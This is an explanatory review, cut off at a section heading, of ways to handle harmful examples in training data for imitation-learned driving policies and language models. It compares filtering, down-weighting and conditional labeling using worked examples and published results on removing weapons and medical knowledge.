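# Filtering, Down-weighting or Labeling Harmful Examples in Human Training Data

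## Three ways to treat harmful examples in human data

In imitation learning, developers record people doing a task, then train a program to copy them. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a paper on traffic rules in driving software, calls this the standard approach for systems that learn driving end to end. Language models such as ChatGPT are also first trained to imitate text that people wrote.

Some of the people recorded in human training data speed, insult strangers or post instructions for making weapons. The data mixes this behavior with good behavior, usually with nothing to mark which is which. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, a method for learning safe behavior from recorded data, point out that illegal driving, such as running a red light, turns up naturally when driving data is collected.

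A developer with mixed data like this can discard the harmful examples (filtering), keep them but give them less influence (down-weighting), or label them as what not to do (labeled negatives). Researchers have tried all three on robots, simulated cars and language models, but disagree on which is best.

### Driving logs and web text are the same problem

Imitation learning produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action the machine could take next in any situation. The simplest training method is behavior cloning. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) write it as finding the policy π that minimizes the average loss −log π(a|s), where s is a recorded situation and a is what the person did there. If a driver braked at a yellow light and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1. If the policy gave braking only 0.1, the loss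 is about 2.3, and training pushes the probability up.

Text generation can also be described in terms of situations and actions. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For this reason, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives the same equivalence for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of mostly web text.

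Fine-tuning, the shorter training after pretraining that uses smaller and more carefully chosen data, can also be imitation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses "imitation learning" to mean applying the ordinary language-modeling loss to the better of two responses. Driving systems have also been compared to language models. Teslarati quotes Dhaval Shroff, who worked on Tesla's driving network, describing it as "like ChatGPT, but for cars".

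Behavior cloning has a well-understood guarantee, which is also why the trained policy reproduces harmful behavior in the data. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that if one of the candidate policies matches the recorded people exactly, the distance between the trained policy's behavior and the people's behavior shrinks toward zero as the data grows. For any score between 0 and 1, the policy's average falls short of the people's average by no more than that distance. This is useful for the scores Rohatgi and colleagues have in mind, such as correctness or text quality.

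But the score in the inequality can also measure harm. If it is 1 when a sequence is harmful and 0 otherwise, the inequality guarantees that the policy's share of harmful sequences will not fall far below the human share. More data makes the policy imitate people more closely, including their harmful behavior. This is an idealization, because real networks never match people exactly, but it shows what the objective rewards.

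The harmful share of a model's output can be tiny on average. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small model on ordinary text and ran a toxicity classifier over 4,096 samples of its output. The mean score was 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the rate can be much higher in some situations, because a policy copies what people do in each one. Korbak and colleagues note that a model prompted with sloppy code tends to continue with sloppy code, even when the user wants good code. By the same logic, a model given an opening that people usually follow with abuse will produce abuse at roughly the human rate.

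A developer could avoid harmful examples by recording only people who behave well, and Tesla tried roughly this. Greenspun (2023) reproduces a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk in which human labelers grade customers' driving videos, looking for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Shroff says in the passage that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". According to the same passage, the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, so a developer who grades strictly needs a very large number of clips to grade. Most groups have no fleet of customers' cars to supply them. Seo and colleagues argue that demonstrations that are both safe and skillful are hard to get from any single expert.

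Language model developers also filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatically removing sexually explicit content and sensitive personal data from Beam's pretraining text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future versions.

### Harmful knowledge and harmful conduct

The word "harmful" covers two different things in web text. Harmful knowledge is information that enables harm, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Harmful conduct is a tendency to behave badly, such as by insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests, and it requires no special information.

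The same treatment may work on one kind of harmful example and fail on another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models still largely lacked knowledge of these threats after as many as 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore it. The researchers also examined another group's models, whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

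They speculate that knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency to be rude or compliant requires no precise facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. The evidence is about two studies on each side, with different models and filters, so this explanation is only a good working hypothesis for now.

Driving logs contain almost nothing but conduct, because running a red light requires no more knowledge than stopping at one. Evidence from driving and robotics therefore applies mainly to harmful conduct in language data, and it does little to show whether a filter can keep a language model ignorant of virology.

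### One loss with an adjustable weight

A single formula holds most of the options. Let x be an example and π(x) the probability that the policy gives to it. For driving, that means the probability of the recorded action in the recorded situation. For text, it means the product of the probabilities of the tokens. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_{x} w(x)\,\log \pi(x)$$

where w(x) is a weight that the developer chooses for each example. (The loss is the same sum with a minus sign.)

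Setting w = 1 for every example gives plain imitation. Filtering sets w = 0 on harmful examples, and down-weighting gives them a weight between 0 and 1, which can vary between examples. One objective that Korbak and colleagues tested multiplies the log-probability of each sentence by exp(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β is an adjustable constant. At β = 0.62, a sentence that is certainly toxic counts a fifth as much as one that is certainly clean. In robotics, Burnwal and colleagues describe DWBC, a method that trains a classifier and uses its output as the weight in the behavioral cloning loss.

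A weight below 0 pushes the policy away from the example. Negative weights need care because log π(x) has no lower limit. Once they outweigh the positive weights on some action, training can keep improving the objective forever by driving that action's probability toward zero. Unlikelihood, a loss that rewards the alternatives to a bad token, avoids this problem.

Conditional training leaves the weight w at 1 and changes the input. The developer puts a good or bad marker in front of each example, and the policy learns the probability of the behavior given the marker. When the policy is used, the developer always supplies the good marker.

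The formula doesn't specify what counts as one example. Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by average score, which can keep an abusive sentence in a long, otherwise decent page and discards any decent sentences in a page that is removed as abusive. Text can also have zero weight without being deleted, whereas filtering, as used here, removes the example altogether. The imitation training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* counted only response tokens in the loss, so the prompt had no weight but the model still received it as input.

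### One hundred drivers at a yellow light

A numerical example shows how the three treatments differ. Driving logs contain 100 cases in which a light turns yellow as a car approaches a junction. In 70 of them the driver brakes safely, and in 30 the driver accelerates and crosses on red. A classifier for unsafe acts flags 90% of the unsafe ones (27) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones (3.5 on average). That leaves 66.5 safe acts and 3 unsafe acts unflagged.

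The weighted objective has an exact solution for the simplest possible policy, a lookup table that stores separate action probabilities for each situation. In each situation, the probability of an action is the total weight on that action divided by the total weight on all actions.

| Treatment | Weight on flagged acts | Safe total | Unsafe total | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
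| Down-weighting | 0.2 | 67.2 | 8.4 | 11.1% |
| Filtering | 0 | 66.5 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Conditional training, good marker | 1, with labels | 66.5 | 3 | 4.3% |

Filtering does not reduce the unsafe share to zero, because the classifier missed three drivers. Down-weighting necessarily falls between filtering and no treatment. A negative weight could reduce the share further than filtering does. At −1/9, the 27 flagged unsafe acts exactly cancel the 3 missed ones, and the unsafe share is zero. Below −1/9, the objective has no maximum, which is the runaway described above.

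The last two rows are the interesting ones. They match, and the match does not depend on the numbers. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied policies that condition on how well a recorded attempt turned out. With unlimited data, they show, conditioning only re-weights what the recorded people did. The same identity holds for a good or bad marker:

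$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{good}) = \pi_{\text{people}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{good} \mid s)}$$

Humans choose the unsafe act with probability 0.30. An unsafe act carries the good marker with probability 0.10, and an act of any kind carries it with probability 0.695. The probability that an act with the good marker is unsafe is therefore 0.30 × 0.10 / 0.695, or 4.3%. Filtering gives the same number by deleting the flagged rows and counting what is left.

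In a lookup table, a conditioned policy given the good marker behaves identically to a filtered policy. The conditioned table also has an entry for the bad marker, which the filtered table lacks, and 88.5% of the acts under that entry are unsafe. If filtering and conditioning produce different behavior under the good marker in a real system, the difference must come from what a neural network shares across situations.

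### What sharing changes

A network uses the same parameters in every situation, so training on a flagged action in one situation changes its behavior in every other. This could help the network learn useful things from harmful examples. A reckless driver's log still shows how cars respond to steering and how wide a lane is, and an abusive post still shows how grammar works. But training on these examples could also spread the harmful behavior to situations where it isn't wanted.

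The clearest measurements come from game-playing and simulated robots, where "good" means a high score rather than safe behavior. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a network that conditions on the score of the recorded attempt, and compared it with cloning only the best 10% of the data. With plentiful data from simulated robots, the two methods performed about equally well, averaging 56.1 for conditioning and 56.7 for cloning.

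When data was scarce, conditioning did far better than cloning only the best examples. On the Atari game Pong, with training on 1% of the recorded play, conditioning scored 106.1, cloning the best tenth of that data scored 2.5, and cloning all of it, including the bad play, scored 85.2. Most of the gap between the first two scores therefore came from discarding examples.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, argued that when the score arrives only at the end of an attempt, conditioning on it does little more than identify the good attempts for the network, so the resulting policy should resemble filtered cloning. In their tests, filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on 7 of 9 simulated locomotion datasets, with an average of 78.2 against 75.4.

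But that comparison also changes the type of network. When Omori and colleagues trained the same transformer on the filtered data, it averaged 72.9, a little worse than with conditioning. On two robot-arm tasks, filtering did a little better. Most of these differences were smaller than the spread between runs. With plenty of data, the two methods perform about equally well, which is roughly what the lookup table predicts.

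Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the pattern. Cloning only the best tenth of the examples leaves less data to learn from, while conditioning uses all the examples but requires fitting a more complicated function. They expect conditioning to work better when the bad attempts still contain useful information about how the environment works.

### When the classifier flags everything

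Filtering loses the most when it removes every example of a rare situation, and averages over common situations hide that loss. Suppose the traffic signals at a junction have failed, and only four drivers in the logs encountered this. All four drove straight through without slowing, and the classifier correctly flags all four.

None of the three methods works in a lookup table here, because the data contains no example of the right behavior when a signal fails. Filtering leaves the table with no entry for that situation. Down-weighting gives every act in that situation a weight of 0.2, so the weights cancel in normalization and the policy still copies the unsafe behavior 100% of the time. Conditional training has no acts under the good marker, so the formula above becomes zero divided by zero.

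A network can also use what it learned at other junctions. After filtering, it has to rely on that alone, because it has never trained on a dark junction. The conditioned network has trained on dark junctions, including where the cross traffic comes from, and has learned at thousands of other places how actions marked good differ from actions marked bad. It might combine the two and slow down, or it might repeat the only behavior in its data for dark junctions. The error bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove gives no useful guarantee here, because it grows without limit as the share of good outcomes in the data goes to zero.

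Rare situations of this kind are a major problem for behavior cloning in driving. *RedLight-VLA* describes junctions with signals as the place where behavior cloning is weakest and mistakes are most serious. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a simulator study, identifies the range of situations in the demonstrations as the fundamental limit on behavior cloning. Filtering web text can create a similar gap. If every page that uses a piece of extremist slang is hateful, a filter that removes all of those pages leaves the model unable to interpret the slang when a user types it.

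### Three positions and five questions

Advocates of filtering argue that developers should keep a behavior out of a model by never training the model on it, and that a careful filter loses little else. Advocates of down-weighting argue that harmful examples also contain useful information, so developers should reduce each example's influence according to how harmful it looks rather than remove it. Advocates of labeling argue that a model needs examples of harm to distinguish it from acceptable behavior, and that a marker or a corrective loss lets the model learn from those examples without copying them.

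They part on five questions:

1. How much general capability does each treatment cost?
2. Does a model have to see harm in order to recognize and avoid it?
3. Does the protection survive deliberate attack, and later training on data that may be entirely harmless?
4. What happens when the labels are wrong, as they were for 6.5 of the 100 drivers?
5. Does harm that a developer keeps behind a label stay there?

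## The case for discarding harmful examples

Developers usually deal with harmful knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse dangerous questions or running a second program that blocks bad requests. Either way, the knowledge stays in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and people find ways to reach it. Some reword a question until the model answers it, which is called a jailbreak. If the developer has released the weights, others download them and train the model further until it stops refusing. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier research in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing a capability from a pretrained model is extremely hard.

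Advocates of filtering would rather the model never learn dangerous knowledge. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026), the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses a question about bombs. This protection doesn't depend on the model's behavior, whereas a refusal protects people only if the model still behaves as its developer intended when someone asks a dangerous question.

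The same argument counts against conditional training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained with markers for good and bad text has still learned the harmful material, so a jailbreak might bring it out.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, which releases downloadable models, suggests that a clever model often couldn't work out the missing knowledge for itself because, as O'Brien and colleagues also argued, such knowledge comes from particular documents. In biology, those documents contain experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model doesn't get by reasoning. The company presents this as a hypothesis and concedes that a capable enough model might re-derive what the developer removed.

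The argument is weaker for harmful conduct, which needs no special knowledge.

### Building a filter

The developer first has to define the harm, which is harder than it sounds. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology. They counted virology, human physiology and medical devices as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They based these choices mostly on which topics appeared in the medical exams they planned to use as tests. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic defined weapons information with a set of rules they call a constitution.

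The developer then uses a classifier to apply the definition to more text than people could read. The classifier can be a language model or something as crude as a list of forbidden words. It scores each piece of text, and the developer removes everything above some threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used several stages, combining fixed rules with a trained classifier.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful. These invented numbers show what might happen at three thresholds:

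| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Good documents lost | Harmful share of what remains | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0.50% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.20% | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 900 | 0.01% | 0.18 |

The last column is a standard grade for classifiers. It combines precision (the share of removed documents that really were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the filter removed):

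$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 80/120 and recall is 80/100, so F1 is 0.73, the highest of the three. But F1 gives equal weight to missing a harmful document and losing a good one. A developer worried about engineered pathogens presumably considers the miss worse, and might prefer the threshold of 0.1 despite its very low F1.

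That threshold removes a tenth of the data, but this may not badly damage the model. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used also removed about 10% of their training data, and scores on most of their benchmarks barely changed. The results led them to think that developers filter too little more often than too much.

Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch on what remains, which is the expensive part. When Rathi and Radford switched their filter on only after 40% of training had passed, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. Because most of the benefit comes from filtering early, a developer could restore the removed material near the end of training and give that version only to users it trusts.

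### Deleting a drive, a page or a word

Developers who train on driving data with behavior cloning can delete part of a trajectory, the full record of one trip and the natural unit to delete, because the method scores each recorded moment separately. If a driver runs one red light in a forty-minute commute, a developer can delete the seconds around the junction and keep the ordinary driving in the rest of the trip. It is harder to decide when the bad behavior began. If the driver was already going too fast to stop, deleting only the crossing leaves the mistake that caused it in the data.

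Web text has the same problem, and Rathi and Radford measured it. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged pages were of average length, removing them discarded non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus.

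The stray tokens matter because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents.

A developer can filter tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, so they stay in the text with zero weight. In token removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model never sees the original. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but it also lets the model learn something about the medical words from their surroundings, which the developer was trying to avoid.

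### Anthropic's test on weapons information

Chen and colleagues tried filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six types of classifier. The best on their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written rules, reached an F1 of 0.96 but cost too much to run on the entire pretraining corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, which reached 0.94.

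The smaller classifier worked better on its own. When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. One possible cause is the test. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they had language models write both the harmful and the harmless ones, which may be quite different from real web pages.

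Test scores are also hard to carry over to real training data because harmful documents are rare. A classifier that catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set split evenly between the two. On the 10,000 documents in the table above, it would flag 94 harmful documents and 594 harmless ones, and its F1 would fall to 0.24. Its error rates would be the same, but it would flag more harmless documents than harmful ones because there are so many more of them.

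To measure the filter's effect, the team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might do worse merely because it had less training data. They then evaluated both models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

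The unfiltered model got 33.7% of the questions right and the filtered model got 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which looks odd for a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The explanation is that each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would still score 25%. What counts is the margin above that:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

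Subtracting chance is right, but it also makes the result look modest. If a model either has learned an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means that it had learned about 12% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% means about 8%. The unfiltered model had therefore learned little about weapons, and the filtered one had learned about two-thirds as much. The gap between the scores is also small enough for noise to matter. Each score has an uncertainty of ±0.4 points, and if those are standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%.

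At the chosen threshold of 0.939, the team found no significant drop in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, prose, code or math. The math results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. Filtering too aggressively hurt harmless chemistry and biology most, as expected given how close they are to the material being filtered.

This filter caused little loss of ability but removed less than half of the harmful knowledge. Advocates of filtering need evidence that a filter can remove nearly all of it.

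### Removing medicine from a language model

Rathi and Radford supply the best evidence of that kind, though they used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous. They wanted a model that knew as little about medicine as possible but was still good at everything else, including biology. They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the individual weights).

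Labeling single tokens is awkward, because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked. A word list won't do either, since "virus" might refer to influenza or to a computer. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. The procedure went like this:

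1. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had about 600 medical ones.
2. They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four standard deviations above the average.
3. They then looked at the neighbors of each marked token and marked those too if they activated any medical feature at all, repeating this until nothing changed. The last step catches all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

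Running this on the full corpus would have cost far too much, so they labeled a sample and used it to train a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text, against 0.81 for a larger off-the-shelf model, and cost a small fraction of what pretraining cost.

Token filtering beat document filtering at every setting tested, from removing 3% of all tokens to removing 50%. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, the models trained with token filtering were better at biology.

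The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly with token filtering, and other subjects were unaffected. On open-ended health questions, the models with token filtering were between 10 and 20 times less correct than the unfiltered one (the paper gives both figures). One of them claimed that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute to botulism.

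Rathi and Radford's headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal. They estimated that an unfiltered model could predict medical articles as well as this filtered model did with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the 30-fold one. When developers increase training data in proportion to model size, as these researchers did, computation grows with roughly the square of the size. One seven-thousandth of the computation therefore corresponds to a model with about 22 million parameters, but the smallest in the series had 61 million, so the figure seems to rest on extending a trend line past the last measured point. A more cautious reading is that the filtered model was worse at medicine than the smallest unfiltered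 one, which would put the slowdown at 900-fold or more, still a very large effect. The 30-fold figure, for document filtering, corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters, well within the measured range.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging for advocates, because larger models learn more from each example and might therefore have learned more from the harmful ones the filters missed. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could still reverse for models much larger than those they tested, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples or from material found with a search tool.

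They also compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to scramble a trained model's knowledge of a topic. To restore the largest model to normal medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, although further errors mattered less and less. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. However, such aggressive filtering lowered every model's performance.

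Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are less expensive than token labels, were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. In another test, a large token classifier trained on the output of a weak one outperformed the weak one, while a document classifier did worse.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about medicine will still get medical questions, and its developer would like it to decline them rather than give false answers. But the model may not be able to recognize a topic it has never studied.

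Rathi and Radford first checked whether the filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from others. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and the classifiers did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The gap was smaller for larger models.

They then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and didn't refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering did poorly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

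Surprisingly, the token-filtered model's ignorance helps it recognize the kind of content that was filtered out. The researchers' explanation is that it only has to notice that the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't carry over to toxic language, because insults use words that the model has seen in plenty of harmless sentences. Earlier studies found that models that saw fewer toxic examples in training were worse at recognizing toxic language.

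A further test supports this explanation. Rathi and Radford tested whether the models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease, two topics inside the removed domain. The token-filtered models were much worse at this than the unfiltered one. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse every medical question, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only the harmful ones. This could be a serious handicap for weapons topics, where harmless and harmful questions may both fall inside the removed domain.

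### Which developers filter

Most leading developers do at least some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Few say much about removing dangerous knowledge in particular, though OpenAI is an exception. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the document for OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), in which the company reports filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies are otherwise incredibly secretive about pretraining.

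The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists filters for sexual content and personal data as one half of Beam's safety work. The other half is further training on how the model should behave. Thinking Machines is interested in withholding dangerous biology from models during training, but treats this as a research question and doesn't claim to have done it for its released models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

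The most informative recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice tasks used later in training, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor, so one generation of general progress raised the score by more than the filtering lowered it.

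That is far above the near-chance scores in medicine, for at least two possible reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than a thousand times larger than Rathi and Radford's biggest model, so it may learn more from whatever the filter missed. The other possible reason is that exam questions on drugs and symptoms depend on facts that either were in the training data or weren't, while finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, an ability Moonshot deliberately kept. The second reason seems more likely, but nobody has tested this by filtering a factual subject out of the training data for a model of that size.

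O'Brien considers Moonshot's results weak and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models. By autumn 2026 O'Brien also thought that *Deep Ignorance* might have been too optimistic. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material or paste that material into the prompt.

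## The case for weighting harmful examples down

A filter either keeps or removes each example, but harm is often a matter of degree. Suppose one driver enters a junction a tenth of a second after the light turns red, and another enters three seconds after. A filter has to treat the two examples alike or draw a line somewhere between them. With weights, a developer can give the first example nearly full influence in training and the second almost none.

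A harmful record can contain a lot of good behavior, but the developer often can't remove only the bad part, because the label comes from an event and covers the whole record. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for learning safe behavior from mixed recordings, gives as examples black-box data from crashed cars and chatbot replies that users report as toxic.

Labels are also uncertain, and weighting has a drawback when they are. Suppose a classifier rates 1,000 driving clips as 95% likely to be safe and another 1,000 as 60% likely, and both ratings are accurate on average. The data then contains 1,550 safe clips and 450 unsafe ones.

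| Treatment | Total weight on safe clips | Total weight on unsafe clips | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,550 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Weight each clip by its chance of being safe | 1,262.5 | 287.5 | 18.5% |
| Delete clips rated below 70% | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

Filtering loses 600 clips' worth of safe driving, and weighting loses less than half of that. But weighting barely reduces the unsafe share, because it down-weights the safe and unsafe clips in the doubtful group equally. Weighting is worthwhile only when the weights separate good behavior from bad, so most research on it tries to find better weights.

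### How a classifier produces weights

Many weighting methods in robotics rely on a density ratio, which is how much more often a state and action occur in one dataset than in another. A classifier can estimate this ratio, which can't be found by counting because no two recorded situations are exactly alike.

Take a small set of recordings from trusted drivers and a large mixed set. Train a classifier to output a number d(s, a) near 1 for steps from the trusted set and near 0 for steps from the mixed set, with the two sets counting equally. If a step has frequency p_T in the trusted set and p_M in the mixed set, its contribution to the classifier's objective is

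$$p_T \log d + p_M \log(1-d)$$

This is largest when p_T/d = p_M/(1 − d), which rearranges to

$$\frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{p_T}{p_M}$$

So the output of an ideal classifier gives the density ratio directly.

At the yellow light from earlier, 70% of the mixed drivers brake and 30% accelerate. If trusted drivers brake 98% of the time, then d for braking is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.70), or 0.583, and the ratio is 1.4. For accelerating, d is 0.0625 and the ratio is about 0.067. Weighting by these ratios turns 70 braking cases into 98 and 30 accelerating cases into 2, so a policy cloned from the weighted mixture behaves exactly like the trusted drivers.

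The developer uses the mixed set instead of cloning the trusted drivers directly because the small trusted set covers far fewer situations. If the classifier generalizes, the developer gets something like trusted behavior in situations that no trusted driver encountered.

The same calculation finds bad steps even when the labels apply only to whole trips. Ordinary cruising is about as common in trips that ended in a crash as in other trips, so a classifier that compares the two sets gives cruising steps a ratio near 1. Running a red light is much more common in the crash trips, so its ratio is far from 1.

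Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the plain version on simulated robots. They trained a classifier on mixed data plus an extra set of expert data, used d/(1 − d) as the weight, and dropped steps whose weight fell below a threshold. On average, this beat leading methods that learn from recorded rewards. They treat the method as an upper benchmark because developers usually lack the extra expert data. Since it combines weighting with filtering, the result doesn't show that weighting works better than filtering.

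Xu, Li and colleagues also distinguish two ratios. One compares only the actions people take once they are in a situation. The other also counts how often they get into that situation. If a driver speeds down a residential street and then brakes hard for a child, the braking gets a high weight under the first ratio and a low one under the second, because trusted drivers rarely go that fast there. They prefer the second ratio because they argue that training on actions from bad situations makes a policy generalize poorly. This is debatable for safety, because a car that ends up going too fast still has to be able to brake.

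### Finding good demonstrations in a bad dataset

With limited data, a flexible classifier can memorize which set each step came from. The weights would then be useless, because the classifier would output 1 for every step in the trusted set and 0 for every step in the mixed set, including those an expert took.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, deal with this in a method called discriminator-weighted behavior cloning, or DWBC. ("Discriminator" is another word for the classifier.) Let η be the share of the mixed set that came from experts. The classifier minimizes

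$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}[-\log(1-d)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-d)]$$

The middle term penalizes high outputs on the whole mixed set, and the last term subtracts the part of that penalty due to expert steps. This leaves only the penalty for non-expert steps, even though nobody has labeled them. If η is right, the best output for a step is the probability that an expert produced it. Xu and colleagues also give the classifier the policy's probability for the action as an input. A good policy gives high probability to expert actions, so the classifier and the policy improve together.

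The cloning loss then weights each step from the mixed set by 1/(1 − d). Xu and colleagues limit d to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weight ranges from about 1.1 to 10, and an obviously bad step has a ninth of the influence of an obviously good one. If 90% of the mixed steps are bad, and the classifier gives every bad step 0.1 and every good step 0.9, the bad steps still make up half of the set's total weight. A developer can compensate by raising the separate weight on the expert set.

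The experiments used simulated walking robots and robot hands. In one, Xu and colleagues took ten expert recordings of a hopping robot, mixed nine into 1,000 recordings of random movement and labeled only the tenth as expert. On a scale where an expert scores 100, cloning the labeled recording scored 24.2, cloning the mixed set scored 2.3 and DWBC scored 86.7, so DWBC had evidently found most of the expert recordings in the mixed set.

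DWBC came first on 27 of 36 tasks overall, but most of those wins came from datasets like the hopping robot's, which combined expert recordings with very poor ones. Where the recordings ranged more evenly from bad to good, DWBC won only about half the time. This is a problem for the argument from degree, because graded weights should help most on graded data. The bad recordings were also only unskilled, so the experiments don't directly show how well DWBC works on skilled but dangerous behavior.

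Fan, He and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*: DWBC's weights measure how much a step resembles an expert's, so a decent but inexpert step gets little weight even when the policy could learn from it. Their method instead weights each step by the estimated probability that it beats what the current policy would do, and sets the weight to zero when that probability is below one half. This makes sense for skill but is riskier for safety, because early in training a harmful step, such as running a red light slowly, may well beat what the policy would do and so receive weight.

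All these methods also need a classifier that works when trusted data is scarce, which is when developers most want to use them. According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), a severe imbalance between expert and mixed data tends to bias the classifier's decision boundary. The paper proposes adding a term to the classifier's loss to reduce this bias.

### Subtracting the unsafe drivers

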